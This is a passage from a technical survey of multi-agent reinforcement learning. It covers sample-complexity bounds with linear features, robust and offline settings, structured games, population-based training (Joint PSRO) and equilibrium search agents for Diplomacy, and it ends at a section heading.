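The bounds for V-learning, SPoCMAR and their successors all grow with the number of states. A Go board has $3^{361}$ (about $10^{172}$) configurations, so these bounds are useless for games of that size. Players will never see most states in such a game and can only learn about them from similar ones, which requires an assumption about how states resemble one another. Other assumptions restrict how players affect one another, and some of these make even a Nash equilibrium easy to find.

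### Values as weighted sums of features

Function approximation replaces the table of values with a formula that has few unknowns. In the linear version, each player $i$ has a list of $d$ known features for every state and every action of their own, written as a vector $\phi_i(s,a_i)$. The assumption is that the value of an action is a weighted sum of its features:

$$Q_{i,h}(s,a_i)=\phi_i(s,a_i)^{\top}\theta_{i,h}.$$

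An airline might use the fuel price, the number of idle planes and its own fare as features. Once it has estimated the $d$ weights in $\theta_{i,h}$, it can estimate the value of actions in states it has never visited.

An ordinary table is the special case with one feature for each state-action pair. Fewer features are needed when states fall into groups whose members behave alike. With ten groups and ten actions, 100 features are enough, however many states there are. In a road network where delays add up along a route, one feature per road is enough, although the number of routes can grow exponentially with the number of roads.

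Early work used features of the joint action. Under this approach, a tabular game with 100 states and ten players, each with ten actions, needs $10^{12}$ features, which brings back the curse of many players. In 2023, *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space*, by Cui, Zhang and Du, and *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency*, by Wang and colleagues, independently gave each player their own features. The same game then needs only 1,000 features per player. This is enough for a CCE because a player who considers opting out only needs to value their own actions against the others' play.

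The weights now depend on the others' policies, so players must estimate them again whenever those policies change. The values must also be linear against every policy that the algorithm might make the others play, which is a strong assumption. If the others could play any policy, they could change their behaviour in a single state, and the player's expected rewards would change only in that state. The features would have to represent such a change separately for every state in which the others matter, so at each step $d$ would have to be at least the number of these states. Features can therefore shrink the game only if the others' policies also treat many states alike. Grouped states meet this condition when every player's features depend on the state only through its group, because the algorithm then chooses the same action probabilities throughout a group.

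### Learning with features

Like SPoCMAR, Cui, Zhang and Du's algorithm, PReFI, keeps a policy cover and works backwards from the last step. At step $h$ the players run many rounds of Hedge, and each round goes as follows:

1. Each player in turn collects a fresh batch of episodes. Everyone follows policies from the cover until step $h$. That player then continues with the old policy for one more action, while the others use their current Hedge strategies.
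2. The player chooses weights by least squares, so that the weighted sum of features predicts the reward plus the estimated value of the next state.
3. The player adds a bonus of $\beta\sqrt{\phi^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\phi}$ to the prediction, where $\Sigma$ is the sum of $\phi\phi^{\top}$ over the batch plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. In the tabular case, $\Sigma$ simply counts visits and the bonus shrinks like one over the square root of the count.
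4. Hedge uses the resulting values of all the player's actions to update the strategy.

The plan for step $h$ picks one of the rounds at random, using a seed that all players share. Once every step is planned, the players follow the plan until it has provided enough new information about some player's features, then add it to the cover. At the end they keep the plan with the smallest gap between the optimistic and pessimistic estimates of its value.

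V-learning and SPoCMAR save samples by running bandit algorithms. Finding a suitable bandit algorithm for linear features was still an open problem, so PReFI estimates the values of all actions from a new batch of samples in every round. Both the number of rounds and the size of a batch grow like $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the total number of samples grows like $1/\varepsilon^4$.

PReFI runs in time polynomial in the number of features and actions, even though it nominally runs Hedge in every state. The players can store the weights and the matrix $\Sigma$ from each round and compute their action probabilities in a state only when they reach it. They need to exchange a few bits whenever the cover changes, which happens about $mHd$ times, where $m$ is the number of players.

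If the values are only roughly linear, the guarantee weakens gradually. Cui, Zhang and Du measure the misfit by $\nu$, the largest error of the best linear prediction, added up over an episode, and prove that PReFI finds an $(\varepsilon+4\nu)$-CCE. If, over ten steps, the rewards and transition probabilities of states in the same group differ by at most 0.001 at each step, the misfit adds 0.4 to the guaranteed CCE gap, when total rewards can reach 10. If the limit is 0.025 instead, it adds 10, so the theorem guarantees nothing. PReFI does not take $\nu$ as an input or estimate it, so players cannot tell from its output how close their plan is to a CCE.

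### The number of samples

Consider ten players with ten actions each, ten steps, 100 features per player and ε = 0.1. Without constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

| Method | Samples for an ε-CCE | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| PReFI | $m^4H^{10}d^4/\varepsilon^4$ | $10^{26}$ |
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | $m^2H^6d^4A^5/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{23}$ |
| Dai, Cui and Du (2024) | $m^4H^6d^5/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{22}$ |
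| Fan and colleagues (2024), with restarts | $m^2H^6d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{14}$ |

Wang and colleagues get the better dependence on ε, but their players explore by choosing actions uniformly at random, which introduces the factor $A^5$. They explore this way because their analysis requires an error bound fixed in advance, and nobody knew how to prove one for a more efficient exploration rule.

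Dai, Cui and Du showed in *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* that an error estimate that varies with the data is enough, as long as it is small on average. Their players repeat the learning at each step several times and, in each state, keep the run with the smallest total estimated error across all players. Any single run has at least an even chance of an estimate no more than twice the average, so the chance that twenty runs all exceed that level is at most about one in a million. All players must use the same run in a given state, because each player's guarantee depends on what the others did in that run.

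This method needs fewer samples but may take more computing time, because its bonus contains a maximum over all states and actions. That maximum is easy to compute if the features have a simple geometric form, but otherwise the players may have to search through the states they wanted to avoid listing. The bound also omits a factor of $\log S$, which is only about 400 for Go but infinite in a game with infinitely many states.

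*RL in Markov Games with Independent Function Approximation* (Fan et al., 2024) assumes a simulator that can restart from any state the players have already visited. This is why the figure in the last row is much smaller. The paper's bound does not depend on the number of actions as long as the number of states is below about $e^{dA}$, which is $10^{434}$ in the example. The paper leaves open whether an algorithm can keep the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate without a power of $A$ or a logarithm of $S$.

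These bounds improve on tabular ones only for very large games. The best tabular bound for a Markov CCE is $H^6S^2A/\varepsilon^2$, which exceeds Dai, Cui and Du's figure of $10^{22}$ only when the game has more than about three million states.

### Worst-case transitions

The methods so far assume that players will use their plan in the same environment where they learned it. In a robust stochastic game, the environment can change. Each player has a nominal model of the transitions and judges a policy by the worst transition probabilities within a given distance of that model. Suppose the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. If the permitted distance allows 0.1 of the probability to move from the good state to the bad one, the worst-case expected value is 8, compared with 9 under the nominal model.

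Gai and Shi (2026), in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, combine this with separate linear features for each player. They apply the worst case to the average transitions that the others' play produces. Several earlier methods allowed a different worst case for each joint action, and their costs grew exponentially with the number of players. With a simulator that can start from any state and action, Gai and Shi's algorithm needs

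$$\frac{H^9d^3}{\varepsilon^4}$$

samples, up to constants and logarithms, or $10^{19}$ in the example above. In a second setting, players learn over $T$ episodes by practising under altered transition probabilities from within the allowed range. Their total regret is of order $dAH^2\sqrt T$, so about $10^{12}$ episodes bring the average down to 0.1. Both results count data, not computing time.

The nominal transitions and the rewards have to be linear, but the altered transitions can take any form within the allowed distance. This protects players if the environment changes after learning, but not if the features fit the nominal model badly, because the players' estimates would then be wrong from the start.

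### Learning from a fixed and partly false record

Players sometimes cannot experiment and must work with existing data. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), Nika, Mandal and colleagues consider data that contain pairs of episodes and a record of which episode in each pair each player preferred. An attacker has altered a share $\rho$ of the records. The probability that a player prefers an episode rises with its advantage in total reward over the other episode. It is 73% for an advantage of 1 and 95% for an advantage of 3.

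The error due to corruption depends on which policies the data cover. If the data are informative about every feature, Nika and colleagues find an approximate Nash equilibrium with an error nearly proportional to $\rho$. If the data cover only one Nash equilibrium and the policies that result when a single player deviates from it, the error is of order $\sqrt\rho$. Both methods estimate the gain from deviating for every combination of the players' policies, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of states and steps.

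They therefore settle for a CCE, which Optimistic Hedge can find in each state, and the whole method takes quasi-polynomial time. The corruption error is again of order $\sqrt\rho$, where $\rho$ is the share of false records, so the weaker equilibrium saves computation without worsening the rate. Making this error ten times smaller requires a $\rho$ a hundred times smaller, and collecting more data at the same $\rho$ does not reduce it.

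The result still requires data that cover a Nash equilibrium, even though the players no longer try to compute one. Its features also describe joint actions, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of players.

### When the correlation in a CCE is unnecessary

In some games, players can drop the shared randomness from any CCE and get a Nash equilibrium. The simplest case is a one-shot, two-player zero-sum game. The earlier argument about the average strategies of no-regret learners uses only the CCE inequalities, so it applies to every ε-CCE of such a game. If each player samples independently from their own marginal distribution of the ε-CCE, their strategies form a $2\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

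Kalogiannis and Panageas (2023), in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games*, extend this equilibrium collapse to certain games on networks. Each player plays a separate two-player game with every neighbour, using the same action in all of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs. The payoffs of all $n$ players add to zero, and in each state a single player, the controller, determines the transition. Both the network and the controller can differ from state to state.

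Their proof uses a nonlinear program, but a short calculation gives the main idea. Take a Markov ε-CCE, in which player $k$ earns $v_k$, and let $\pi$ be the policy in which everyone keeps their own action probabilities but randomises independently. A deviator's reward is a sum over neighbours, so it depends only on each neighbour's separate probabilities. The transition depends only on the controller's action, so it does not depend on correlation either. Player $k$'s best possible payoff $w_k$ from deviating is therefore the same against $\pi$ as against the CCE, and it is at most $v_k+\varepsilon$. Since payoffs add up to zero under any policy,

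$$\sum_k\big(w_k-V_k^{\pi}\big)=\sum_k w_k\;\le\;\sum_k (v_k+\varepsilon)=n\varepsilon .$$

No term on the left is negative, so no player can gain more than $n\varepsilon$ by leaving $\pi$.

If the game is only nearly zero-sum, with the players' total payoff always between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, the same sum gives the bound $n\varepsilon+2\delta$.

The assumption of one controller per state matters more. Suppose players 1 and 2 each earn 0.05 for choosing "take" and nothing for choosing "wait". If both take at the first step, each loses 0.5 at the second. Otherwise they face the same choice again. Player 3 has no choices and loses whatever the others gain. Under the plan, one of players 1 and 2, chosen at random at each step, takes while the other waits. Each earns 0.05 on average. The best deviation is to wait first and take at the second step, which also earns 0.05, so the plan is an exact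 CCE. If the players randomise independently with the same probabilities, both take at the first step a quarter of the time, and each averages about −0.08. Either could then gain about 0.13 by waiting first and taking at the second step. This example simplifies the counterexample of Kalogiannis and Panageas. Their text swaps the two destinations from the first state, and with that rule the plan would not be a CCE.

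In games that meet the assumptions, any polynomial-time method for finding a Markov CCE also gives a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time. With ten players, a 0.1-Nash equilibrium requires a CCE with an error of 0.01, which multiplies a bound of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ by 100. The result also applies to discounted games if they are truncated after enough steps, though the resulting policy depends on the step number. Whether the collapse extends to history-dependent plans, such as those V-learning produces, was left open.

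### Games with a common potential

In a potential game, players can find a Nash equilibrium without first computing a CCE. When one player changes their own policy, a single function $\Phi$ of the joint policy rises by exactly the amount that player gains. Examples include cooperative games with a shared reward and one-shot games in which drivers choose routes through a congested network.

Cui, Zhang and Du let each player look for a best response while the others keep their policies fixed. The player with the largest estimated gain then switches, and the process stops when no estimated gain exceeds $\varepsilon/2$. Every switch raises $\Phi$ by an amount of order $\varepsilon$. Since $\Phi$ can vary by at most $mH$, about $5mH/\varepsilon$ rounds are enough, which is 5,000 for ten players, ten steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The method uses on the order of $m^2H^7d^4/\varepsilon^3$ samples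 in total. The result is a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises, so players need no shared seed to follow it.

The players have to take turns. If two drivers see that the other road is empty and switch at the same time, both can end up worse off and $\Phi$ can fall.

### Reacting to a crowd

In an aggregative game, other players affect a player only through a summary of their actions, so the game needs a far shorter description than a general one. With 100 players and two actions each, there are about $10^{30}$ joint actions but only 101 possible counts of how many players chose the first action. A mean-field game also treats the crowd as infinite, so no single player affects it. Given the crowd's behaviour, each player faces an ordinary single-player decision problem.

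A real crowd is finite, and its behaviour fluctuates. If $N$ drivers independently take the motorway with the same probability, the share who take it has a standard deviation of at most $1/(2\sqrt N)$. This bound is 0.05 for 100 drivers and 0.005 for 10,000. If a player's reward changes by at most $L$ times the change in this share, using the average share instead of the actual one causes an expected error of at most $L/(2\sqrt N)$. One driver who switches roads also moves the share by $1/N$, which the infinite model ignores. These single-step errors can build up over many steps, because a small change in the crowd can change the next state.

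A mean-field approximation of a CCE must track how the crowd behaves under each value of the shared random seed, because averaging over the seed can describe behavior that never occurs. Suppose a shared coin flip sends all drivers to one of two roads. The share of drivers on the first road is then 0 or 1 with equal probability, however many drivers there are, but averaging over the coin flip gives 0.5.

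In *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games*, Huang, Mu and Chen tried to use the aggregate to speed up learning. Their algorithm is a version of V-learning that divides the visits to each state into stages and restarts its action selection at each stage. It sets the length of the next stage based on how much the aggregate varied during the previous one.

The proven bound is no better than V-learning's for general games. The stage rule also has a rounding problem. The first stage lasts $H$ visits, and the next lasts $\lambda(H+1)$ visits, rounded down, where $\lambda$ is at most 1. Whenever $\lambda$ is below 1, the second stage also lasts $H$ visits, so the stages may never grow and the value estimates may never become accurate. Rounding up would let the stages grow.

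Huang, Mu and Chen tested the method on a game with two fishers, two stock levels and two steps. Each fisher uses three or five nets, and the total number of nets determines how likely the stock is to be high at the next step. The players earned more than with naive independent learning. But with only two players, each can work out the other's action from the total and their own action, so this test cannot show whether summarising a crowd helps. They also measured rewards, not the CCE gap.

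The benefit is clearer in one-shot aggregative games, where Barman and Ligett's algorithm finds an equilibrium with nearly optimal welfare.

### When players cannot see the state

All the guarantees so far assume that every player sees the current state. In a partially observable stochastic game, each player receives only a private signal about the state, as card players do. The best action can then depend on every signal the player has received. With ten possible signals at each step, there are $10^{20}$ possible sequences after 20 steps. Players also have to reason about what the others have seen.

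In *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023), Liu and Zhang studied when this is manageable. They assume that players share some of their information during play, and that the signals are informative enough that different beliefs about the state lead to noticeably different signals. They prove hardness results that justify both assumptions. Under these assumptions, their learning algorithm needs quasi-polynomial time and quasi-polynomially many samples.

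The shared information can replace the visible state, since every player can base their behaviour on it. When signals are informative, recent ones reveal most of what the players need to know, so the players can remember a short window of signals instead of the whole history. However, the players must communicate during play, and unlike V-learning's shared seed, what they share must contain information about the game.

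### Changing the target

Changing the definition of equilibrium can also make the problem easier. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often but do not always choose the best one. In the usual version, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\lambda u}$, where $u$ is its expected payoff against the others' strategies and $\lambda$ measures how precisely the player optimises. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, a player with $\lambda=1$ picks the better one 73% of the time, and a player with $\lambda=5$ picks it 99.3% of the time.

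Mazumdar and colleagues added risk aversion in 2025. A player with risk aversion $\tau$ judges their own strategy $\pi_i$ by the loss

$$\ell_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=\frac1\tau\log\,\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\Big[e^{-\tau u_i(\pi_i,a_{-i})}\Big].$$

For small $\tau$ this is nearly the average loss, and for large $\tau$ it is nearly the worst-case loss. A gamble that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability is worth 0.5 on average, but 0.38 to a player with $\tau=1$ and 0.14 to one with $\tau=5$. In a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, each player minimises this loss plus a term, weighted by $1/\lambda$, that rewards randomisation.

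The new target is still connected to CCEs. A player's risk-averse loss equals the worst loss an imaginary opponent could cause by changing the other players' action probabilities, with a penalty for large changes. Giving each of the $n$ players such an opponent creates a game with $2n$ players. Mazumdar and colleagues proved that when players are sufficiently risk-averse and imprecise, the target equilibrium corresponds to a CCE of this larger game, as reported in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026). No-regret learning can then find it.

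Gonzales and colleagues extended the concept to stochastic games with linear features. Their algorithm estimates action values by regression, adds a bonus for exploration and solves for the equilibrium in each state it reaches. Over $K$ episodes, the regret from learning grows like $\sqrt{Kd^3H^3}$, with further factors for precision and risk aversion. Errors in solving for the equilibrium in each state add a fixed amount of regret per episode, which more data cannot remove. The method uses the values of joint actions, so it does not by itself avoid the curse of many players.

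The main advantage is stability. When players choose among several Nash equilibria, a tiny error in an estimated payoff can make them switch from one to another, as in the game of Bach or Stravinsky. Gonzales and colleagues prove that the new equilibrium changes only in proportion to changes in the payoffs. On coordination benchmarks, their method performed as well as Nash-based ones when players were paired with the partners they had trained with, and better when the partners were unfamiliar.

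The driving example shows what players give up. Each driver gets 1 for going alone, 0 for stopping and −5 in a crash. With $\lambda=0.5$ and no risk aversion, there is exactly one quantal response equilibrium, in which each driver goes about 36% of the time. They crash in 13% of their meetings and average −0.42 each. Either driver could gain 0.42 by always stopping, and the traffic light, a CCE, gives each driver 0.5. With $\lambda=1$ the drivers are more careful, but there are already three equilibria, including one in which the first driver goes 67% of the time and the second 5%.

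Without risk aversion, a player with $A$ actions loses at most $(\ln A)/\lambda$ by choosing imprecisely. To bring this below 0.1 with ten actions, $\lambda$ must be at least 23. As $\lambda$ grows and risk aversion disappears, the target equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium, so the conditions for fast computation must eventually fail unless PPAD-hard problems can be solved quickly.

Risk aversion can also lower a player's average payoff. A player with $\tau=1$ prefers a certain 0.4 to the gamble above, which gives up 0.1 on average. Players who care only about average payoffs could therefore profit by leaving the equilibrium. The bound on total cost in smooth games, such as the factor of 2.5 for road networks, then weakens in proportion to how much they could gain.

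## Solving a smaller game: population training and lookahead search

In the board game Diplomacy, a player can have more than $10^{20}$ possible moves on a single turn. Storing one Hedge weight for each move in a single state would take 800 exabytes. For games of this size, researchers solve a smaller game in which each player has only a few options. A CCE of the smaller game is easy to compute, but it is a CCE of the full game only if no player would gain by switching to one of the options left out.

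### Joint PSRO step by step

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a 2017 method for two-player zero-sum games, keeps a short list of policies for each player and treats each policy as one action of a one-shot game. Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, extended it to any number of players and any payoffs. Their method, Joint PSRO, starts with one policy per player and repeats four steps:

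1. Measure what every player earns under each combination of listed policies. The results form the payoff table of the restricted game.
2. Compute a CCE $\sigma$ of the restricted game.
3. For each player, search all policies of the full game for a best response, the policy that earns most when $\sigma$ determines the others' policies.
4. If no player would gain by committing to their best response, stop. Otherwise add the best responses to the lists.

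To carry out the final plan, a mediator draws one combination of policies from $\sigma$ before the game, and the players use those policies until the game ends. The plan is therefore a common-seed mixture.

We can run the method by hand on the three-by-three game from the first section. Suppose the lists start with Bottom for the row player and Right for the column player, which give them 2 and 7 respectively. Against Right, the row player would get 4 from Top, so Top joins the row player's list. The only CCE of the restricted game is now Top-Right, where the column player gets 1 but would get 3 from Left, so Left joins the column player's list. With these four actions the only CCE is Top-Left. Neither player can gain by switching to any action in the full game, so the method stops without adding Middle or Centre. Each player gets 3, although another CCE of the full game gives each of them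 4.

### Why it stops at a CCE

Let $\sigma$ be a CCE of the restricted game, and let

$$g_i=\max_{\pi_i'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\sigma}\big[V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V_i(\pi)\big]$$

be player $i$'s largest possible gain, where $\pi_i'$ ranges over all policies of the full game. If no $g_i$ is positive, $\sigma$ is by definition a CCE of the full game. If some $g_i$ is positive, the policy that achieves it cannot be on player $i$'s list, because no listed policy gains anything against a CCE of the restricted game. Every round that does not end the process therefore adds at least one new policy. Some best response is always deterministic, and a finite game has finitely many deterministic policies, so the process must stop.

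Marris and colleagues acknowledge that Joint PSRO can still take exponential time in the worst case, though they observed much faster convergence. The number of rounds is unlikely to have a polynomial bound that holds for all games. If it did, and each round took polynomial time, Joint PSRO would produce the short lists of product policies that Foster and colleagues proved hard to find with three players.

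The best response in step 3 is also hard to compute. The responding player can only infer which combination the mediator drew by observing the others' behaviour, as in the earlier two-step example, so a best response generally needs memory. Marris and colleagues compute it by working through the whole game tree, which in a stochastic game grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### Three small games

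Marris and colleagues tested the method with exact best responses and exact payoffs, and gave each run up to six hours. The games were:

- **Three-player Kuhn poker.** Each player gets one of four cards and can bet one chip or not. A player faces four betting situations with each card, which makes $2^{16}=65{,}536$ deterministic policies.
- **Trade Comm with three items.** Two players each hold a secret item, exchange one message each and then propose trades. Both earn 1 if the trades are compatible.
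- **Sheriff.** A smuggler and a sheriff bargain over a bribe.

In Kuhn poker, several versions of the method reduced the CCE gap to zero within numerical accuracy. In Trade Comm, every version that used an exact CCE in step 2 reached the highest possible total payoff, while one that allowed a small gap did not. In Sheriff, the method also reached the highest total payoff of any CCE.

In Trade Comm, the first speaker has $3^3\times 9^9$, or about $10^{10}$, deterministic policies, not the $3^4=81$ per player that Marris and colleagues count. The first speaker chooses one of three messages for each of three items, and one of nine trades for each of nine combinations of own item and message heard.

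A restricted game usually has many CCEs, and the choice among them affects which policies the method discovers. Marris and colleagues favour the one that maximises $1-\sum_\pi\sigma(\pi)^2$, which spreads probability as evenly as the CCE inequalities allow. The best responses therefore have to do well against many combinations of policies instead of one. This CCE is unique, and a quadratic program finds it in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. Choosing the CCE with the highest total payoff can leave the method stuck, and they recommend picking at random when several CCEs tie.

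The method can also look for a correlated equilibrium, but each player then needs a separate best response for every policy the mediator might recommend to them. Each player's list of policies can therefore double in every round. Starting from one policy, it can reach 1,024 after ten rounds, whereas the CCE version adds one policy per player per round and would have 11.

### When reinforcement learning supplies the best responses

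Exact best responses are infeasible to compute in large games, so a reinforcement learning algorithm has to search for them by trial and error. If its payoff were always within δ of the best response's, and the process stopped when no measured gain exceeded ε, the result would be an $(\varepsilon+\delta)$-CCE. But such a δ is usually unknown for neural networks, so the process may stop at a plan that is not an equilibrium because the learner failed to find a profitable deviation.

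The payoff table also becomes slow to estimate. After 50 rounds each player has 51 policies, so three players have 132,651 combinations. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, estimating each entry with a standard error of 0.01 takes up to 2,500 episodes, or up to about 330 million for the whole table. The table grows exponentially with the number of players, and with seven players it has about 900 billion entries.

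Training every policy from scratch is wasteful too, because they all need the same basic skills. In *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Liu, Marris and colleagues (2024) store all policies in one neural network, and a short input vector selects which one it plays. A new policy can reuse what earlier ones have learned, but training it may change the earlier ones.

They illustrate the danger with a game in which player 1 publicly picks left, middle or right, and player 2 earns a reward for picking something else. If player 1 always picks left, player 2 learns what to do after left but not after middle or right. Any behaviour after those two moves is still a best response, because player 1 never makes them. Later training can change that behaviour at random, and a policy that player 1 trains against it then faces an opponent whose responses keep changing.

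Liu and colleagues solve this by freezing a copy of the network during each round. The new policies train against the frozen copy, while the live network learns to imitate both the new policies and all the frozen ones. If the imitation is exact, the method is equivalent to Joint PSRO and the same proof applies, but real networks imitate only approximately. In several small games where Liu and colleagues could compute the CCE gap exactly, the method converged about as fast as exact Joint PSRO. They also applied it to simulated robot control and to a capture-the-flag game played from visual observations, where computing the gap exactly is infeasible.

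A neural network can also perform step 2. *Turbocharging Solution Concepts* (2022) proposes networks that solve games for Nash equilibria, correlated equilibria and CCEs. Errors in this step are easy to detect, because the payoff table gives the gain from every listed deviation, and three players with 51 policies each have only 153 such deviations. An inaccurate solution can still stall the process, since the best response to it may already be on the list.

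### Population training for crowds

In a mean-field game, which replaces the other players with an infinite crowd, the payoff table no longer grows with the number of players, but a table is not enough to describe the restricted game. Suppose the delay on a road equals the square of the share of drivers who use it. A driver on that road has a delay of 1 if everyone else uses it and 0 if nobody else does. Averaging these two table entries gives a delay of 0.5 when half the crowd uses the road, but the actual delay is 0.25.

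Muller, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Equilibria in Mean-Field Games*, adapt PSRO to this setting. Let $\nu$ be a mixture of listed policies that the crowd plays, and $J(\pi,\nu)$ the payoff of policy $\pi$ against that crowd. A plan $\rho$ is a distribution over such mixtures. A seed picks $\nu$ from $\rho$ for the whole crowd, and each player then draws a policy from $\nu$. The plan is a CCE if

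$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu\sim\rho,\;\pi\sim\nu}\big[J(\pi',\nu)-J(\pi,\nu)\big]\;\le\;0$$

for every policy $\pi'$.

Against a fixed crowd, a player's payoff is linear in their own mixture, which is enough for a no-regret rule to work even though the payoff is nonlinear in the crowd's mixture. In each round, a representative player chooses a mixture $\nu_t$, the whole crowd plays it, and the player learns what every listed policy would have earned. With 20 listed policies and payoffs between 0 and 1, Hedge's bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.1 after 150 rounds. A plan that picks one of the 150 mixtures at random is then a 0.1-CCE of the restricted game. A linear program can improve this plan by giving the rounds unequal weights.

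As in Joint PSRO, the algorithm then computes a best response to the plan, adds it to the list, and repeats until the best response is already there. Muller and colleagues report convergence on several test games. To find a Nash equilibrium, they have to search directly for a mixture with a small gap. This problem may have many local optima, so a CCE is again easier to find.

### Searching for the next move in Diplomacy

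Population training chooses policies for the whole game in advance, whereas lookahead search solves a small game during play, for the current move only. The best-known use of lookahead search in a game that mixes cooperation and competition is in Diplomacy, where seven players move armies and fleets on a map of Europe and try to control 18 of its 34 supply centres. All players write their orders at the same time, and an attack often succeeds only if another unit supports it with exactly the right order. In the "no-press" version, players cannot send messages.

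A unit has 26 valid orders on average, so a player with ten units has about $1.4\times10^{14}$ possible moves. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, built an agent, SearchBot, that considers about 50 of them. They first trained a network called the blueprint to imitate people, using 46,148 games from a website. On each turn, SearchBot then does the following:

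1. It lists the moves that the blueprint considers most likely for each player, usually five times as many as the player has units.
2. It estimates the value of a joint move by letting the blueprint play for everyone over the next two or three rounds of movement. A second network then predicts the final scores.
3. It runs regret matching on this small game for 256 to 4,096 iterations and plays its own part of the result.

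Regret matching is a no-regret rule like Hedge. It plays each action with probability

$$p(a)=\frac{\max\{0,R(a)\}}{\sum_{a'}\max\{0,R(a')\}},$$

where $R(a)$ is the regret so far for not having always played $a$. If no regret is positive, it picks an action at random. Seven players with 50 candidates each have 781 billion joint moves, but each iteration draws one move per player and evaluates only the $7\times50=350$ single-player changes to it. A turn took between 2 and 20 minutes.

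SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on the website and averaged 26.6% of the available score, compared with 14.3% for an average player. It ranked 17th of 901 players. One SearchBot playing against six copies of DipNet, an earlier imitation agent, averaged 51.1%, while one DipNet playing against six SearchBots averaged 0.7%.

Gray and colleagues also built an agent that best-responds to the blueprint instead of computing an equilibrium. Against six copies of the blueprint, it scored 69.3%, compared with SearchBot's 52.7%. But it scored only 11.1% against six SearchBots, while one SearchBot scored 17.2% against six of these agents. Computing an equilibrium lowered the agent's score against predictable opponents but protected it better against others.

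### Where the search loses its guarantee

By the no-regret theorem, average play in the small game approaches a CCE. This guarantee does not extend to the full game, partly because the candidate list may omit a decisive move. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows a position in which France is doing well unless Austria plays one of two moves. A random draw selects one of them with a probability of about one in a million.

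The estimated values may also be wrong. If every estimate is within δ of the true value, an ε-CCE of the small game is an $(\varepsilon+2\delta)$-CCE under the true values, because the value of following the equilibrium and the value of deviating can each be off by δ. SearchBot's estimates assume that everyone will follow the blueprint from the next turn on, but SearchBot will search again next turn. So δ could be large even if the estimates matched the blueprint's results perfectly.

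The players also share no random seed. SearchBot draws its move independently from the last iteration's strategy, while the theorem concerns joint play averaged over all iterations. This may have made little difference in practice. Gray and colleagues measured how much players could gain by switching to another candidate if everyone drew independently from their average strategy. They found that the gain fell steadily with more iterations and was about as small when they combined strategies from separate runs of the search. So the average strategies were close to a Nash equilibrium of the small game, although no theorem guarantees this with seven players.

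### Learning without human games

Bakhtin and colleagues removed the human data. Their agent, DORA, starts from random play and trains its value network on the equilibria that its own search computes. After each search it moves the value of the current position $s$ towards

$$r(s)+\gamma\sum_{a}\sigma(a)\,V(f(s,a)),$$

where $\sigma$ is the computed equilibrium and $f(s,a)$ the next position. This is a form of the value iteration that can cycle forever in general games. Bakhtin and colleagues prove that an exact version converges in two-player zero-sum games and state that the guarantee does not extend to general games.

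A second network learns to propose candidates, but it cannot learn about good moves that it never proposes. DORA therefore takes a promising candidate, picks a place on the map and gives new random orders to the units next to that place. It generates many such variations and adds the best one to the list if that variation improves on the current equilibrium. These variations worked much better than entirely random moves.

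In a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, DORA averaged 87% of the available score over 26 games against top players, or 78% after a correction for luck. With seven players, its results depended on the company. The table gives the average score of one agent among six copies of another, where 14.3% would be an equal share:

| One copy of | Six DipNets | Six SearchBots | Six DORAs | Six human-initialised agents |
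|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-initialised agent | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

The human-initialised agent uses the same learning method as DORA but starts from networks trained on human games. It beats SearchBot easily, but both agents do very badly when playing among DORAs. Even two DORAs from separate training runs did badly when each played among copies of the other, scoring 7.5% and 3.2%.

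Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the runs probably settled on different equilibria. For example, if a group always attacks from the north with support from the south, a newcomer who expects the reverse will ruin the attack. An equilibrium guarantees only that no player can gain by deviating alone, which doesn't cover how well a player does when following a different equilibrium from everyone else.

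A later paper, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), describes a remedy that keeps the search close to human habits. It adds a penalty to Hedge for departing from a policy $\tau$ that imitates people. With the others' play fixed, the player then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[u(a)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \pi(a)\propto\tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}.$$

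Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and a second move, worth 0.1 more, the other 10%. With $\lambda=0.1$, the player chooses the better move 23% of the time. According to the paper, this kind of search predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation and played much better.

The penalty also limits how close the result can come to an equilibrium. A player loses at most $\lambda\ln(1/\tau(a^*))$ by not always choosing the best move $a^*$. With $\lambda=0.1$, this bound is 0.23 if people choose the move 10% of the time. If they choose it once in a million times, the bound is 1.38, which guarantees nothing when scores lie between 0 and 1.

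### Counterfactual regret minimisation with more than two players

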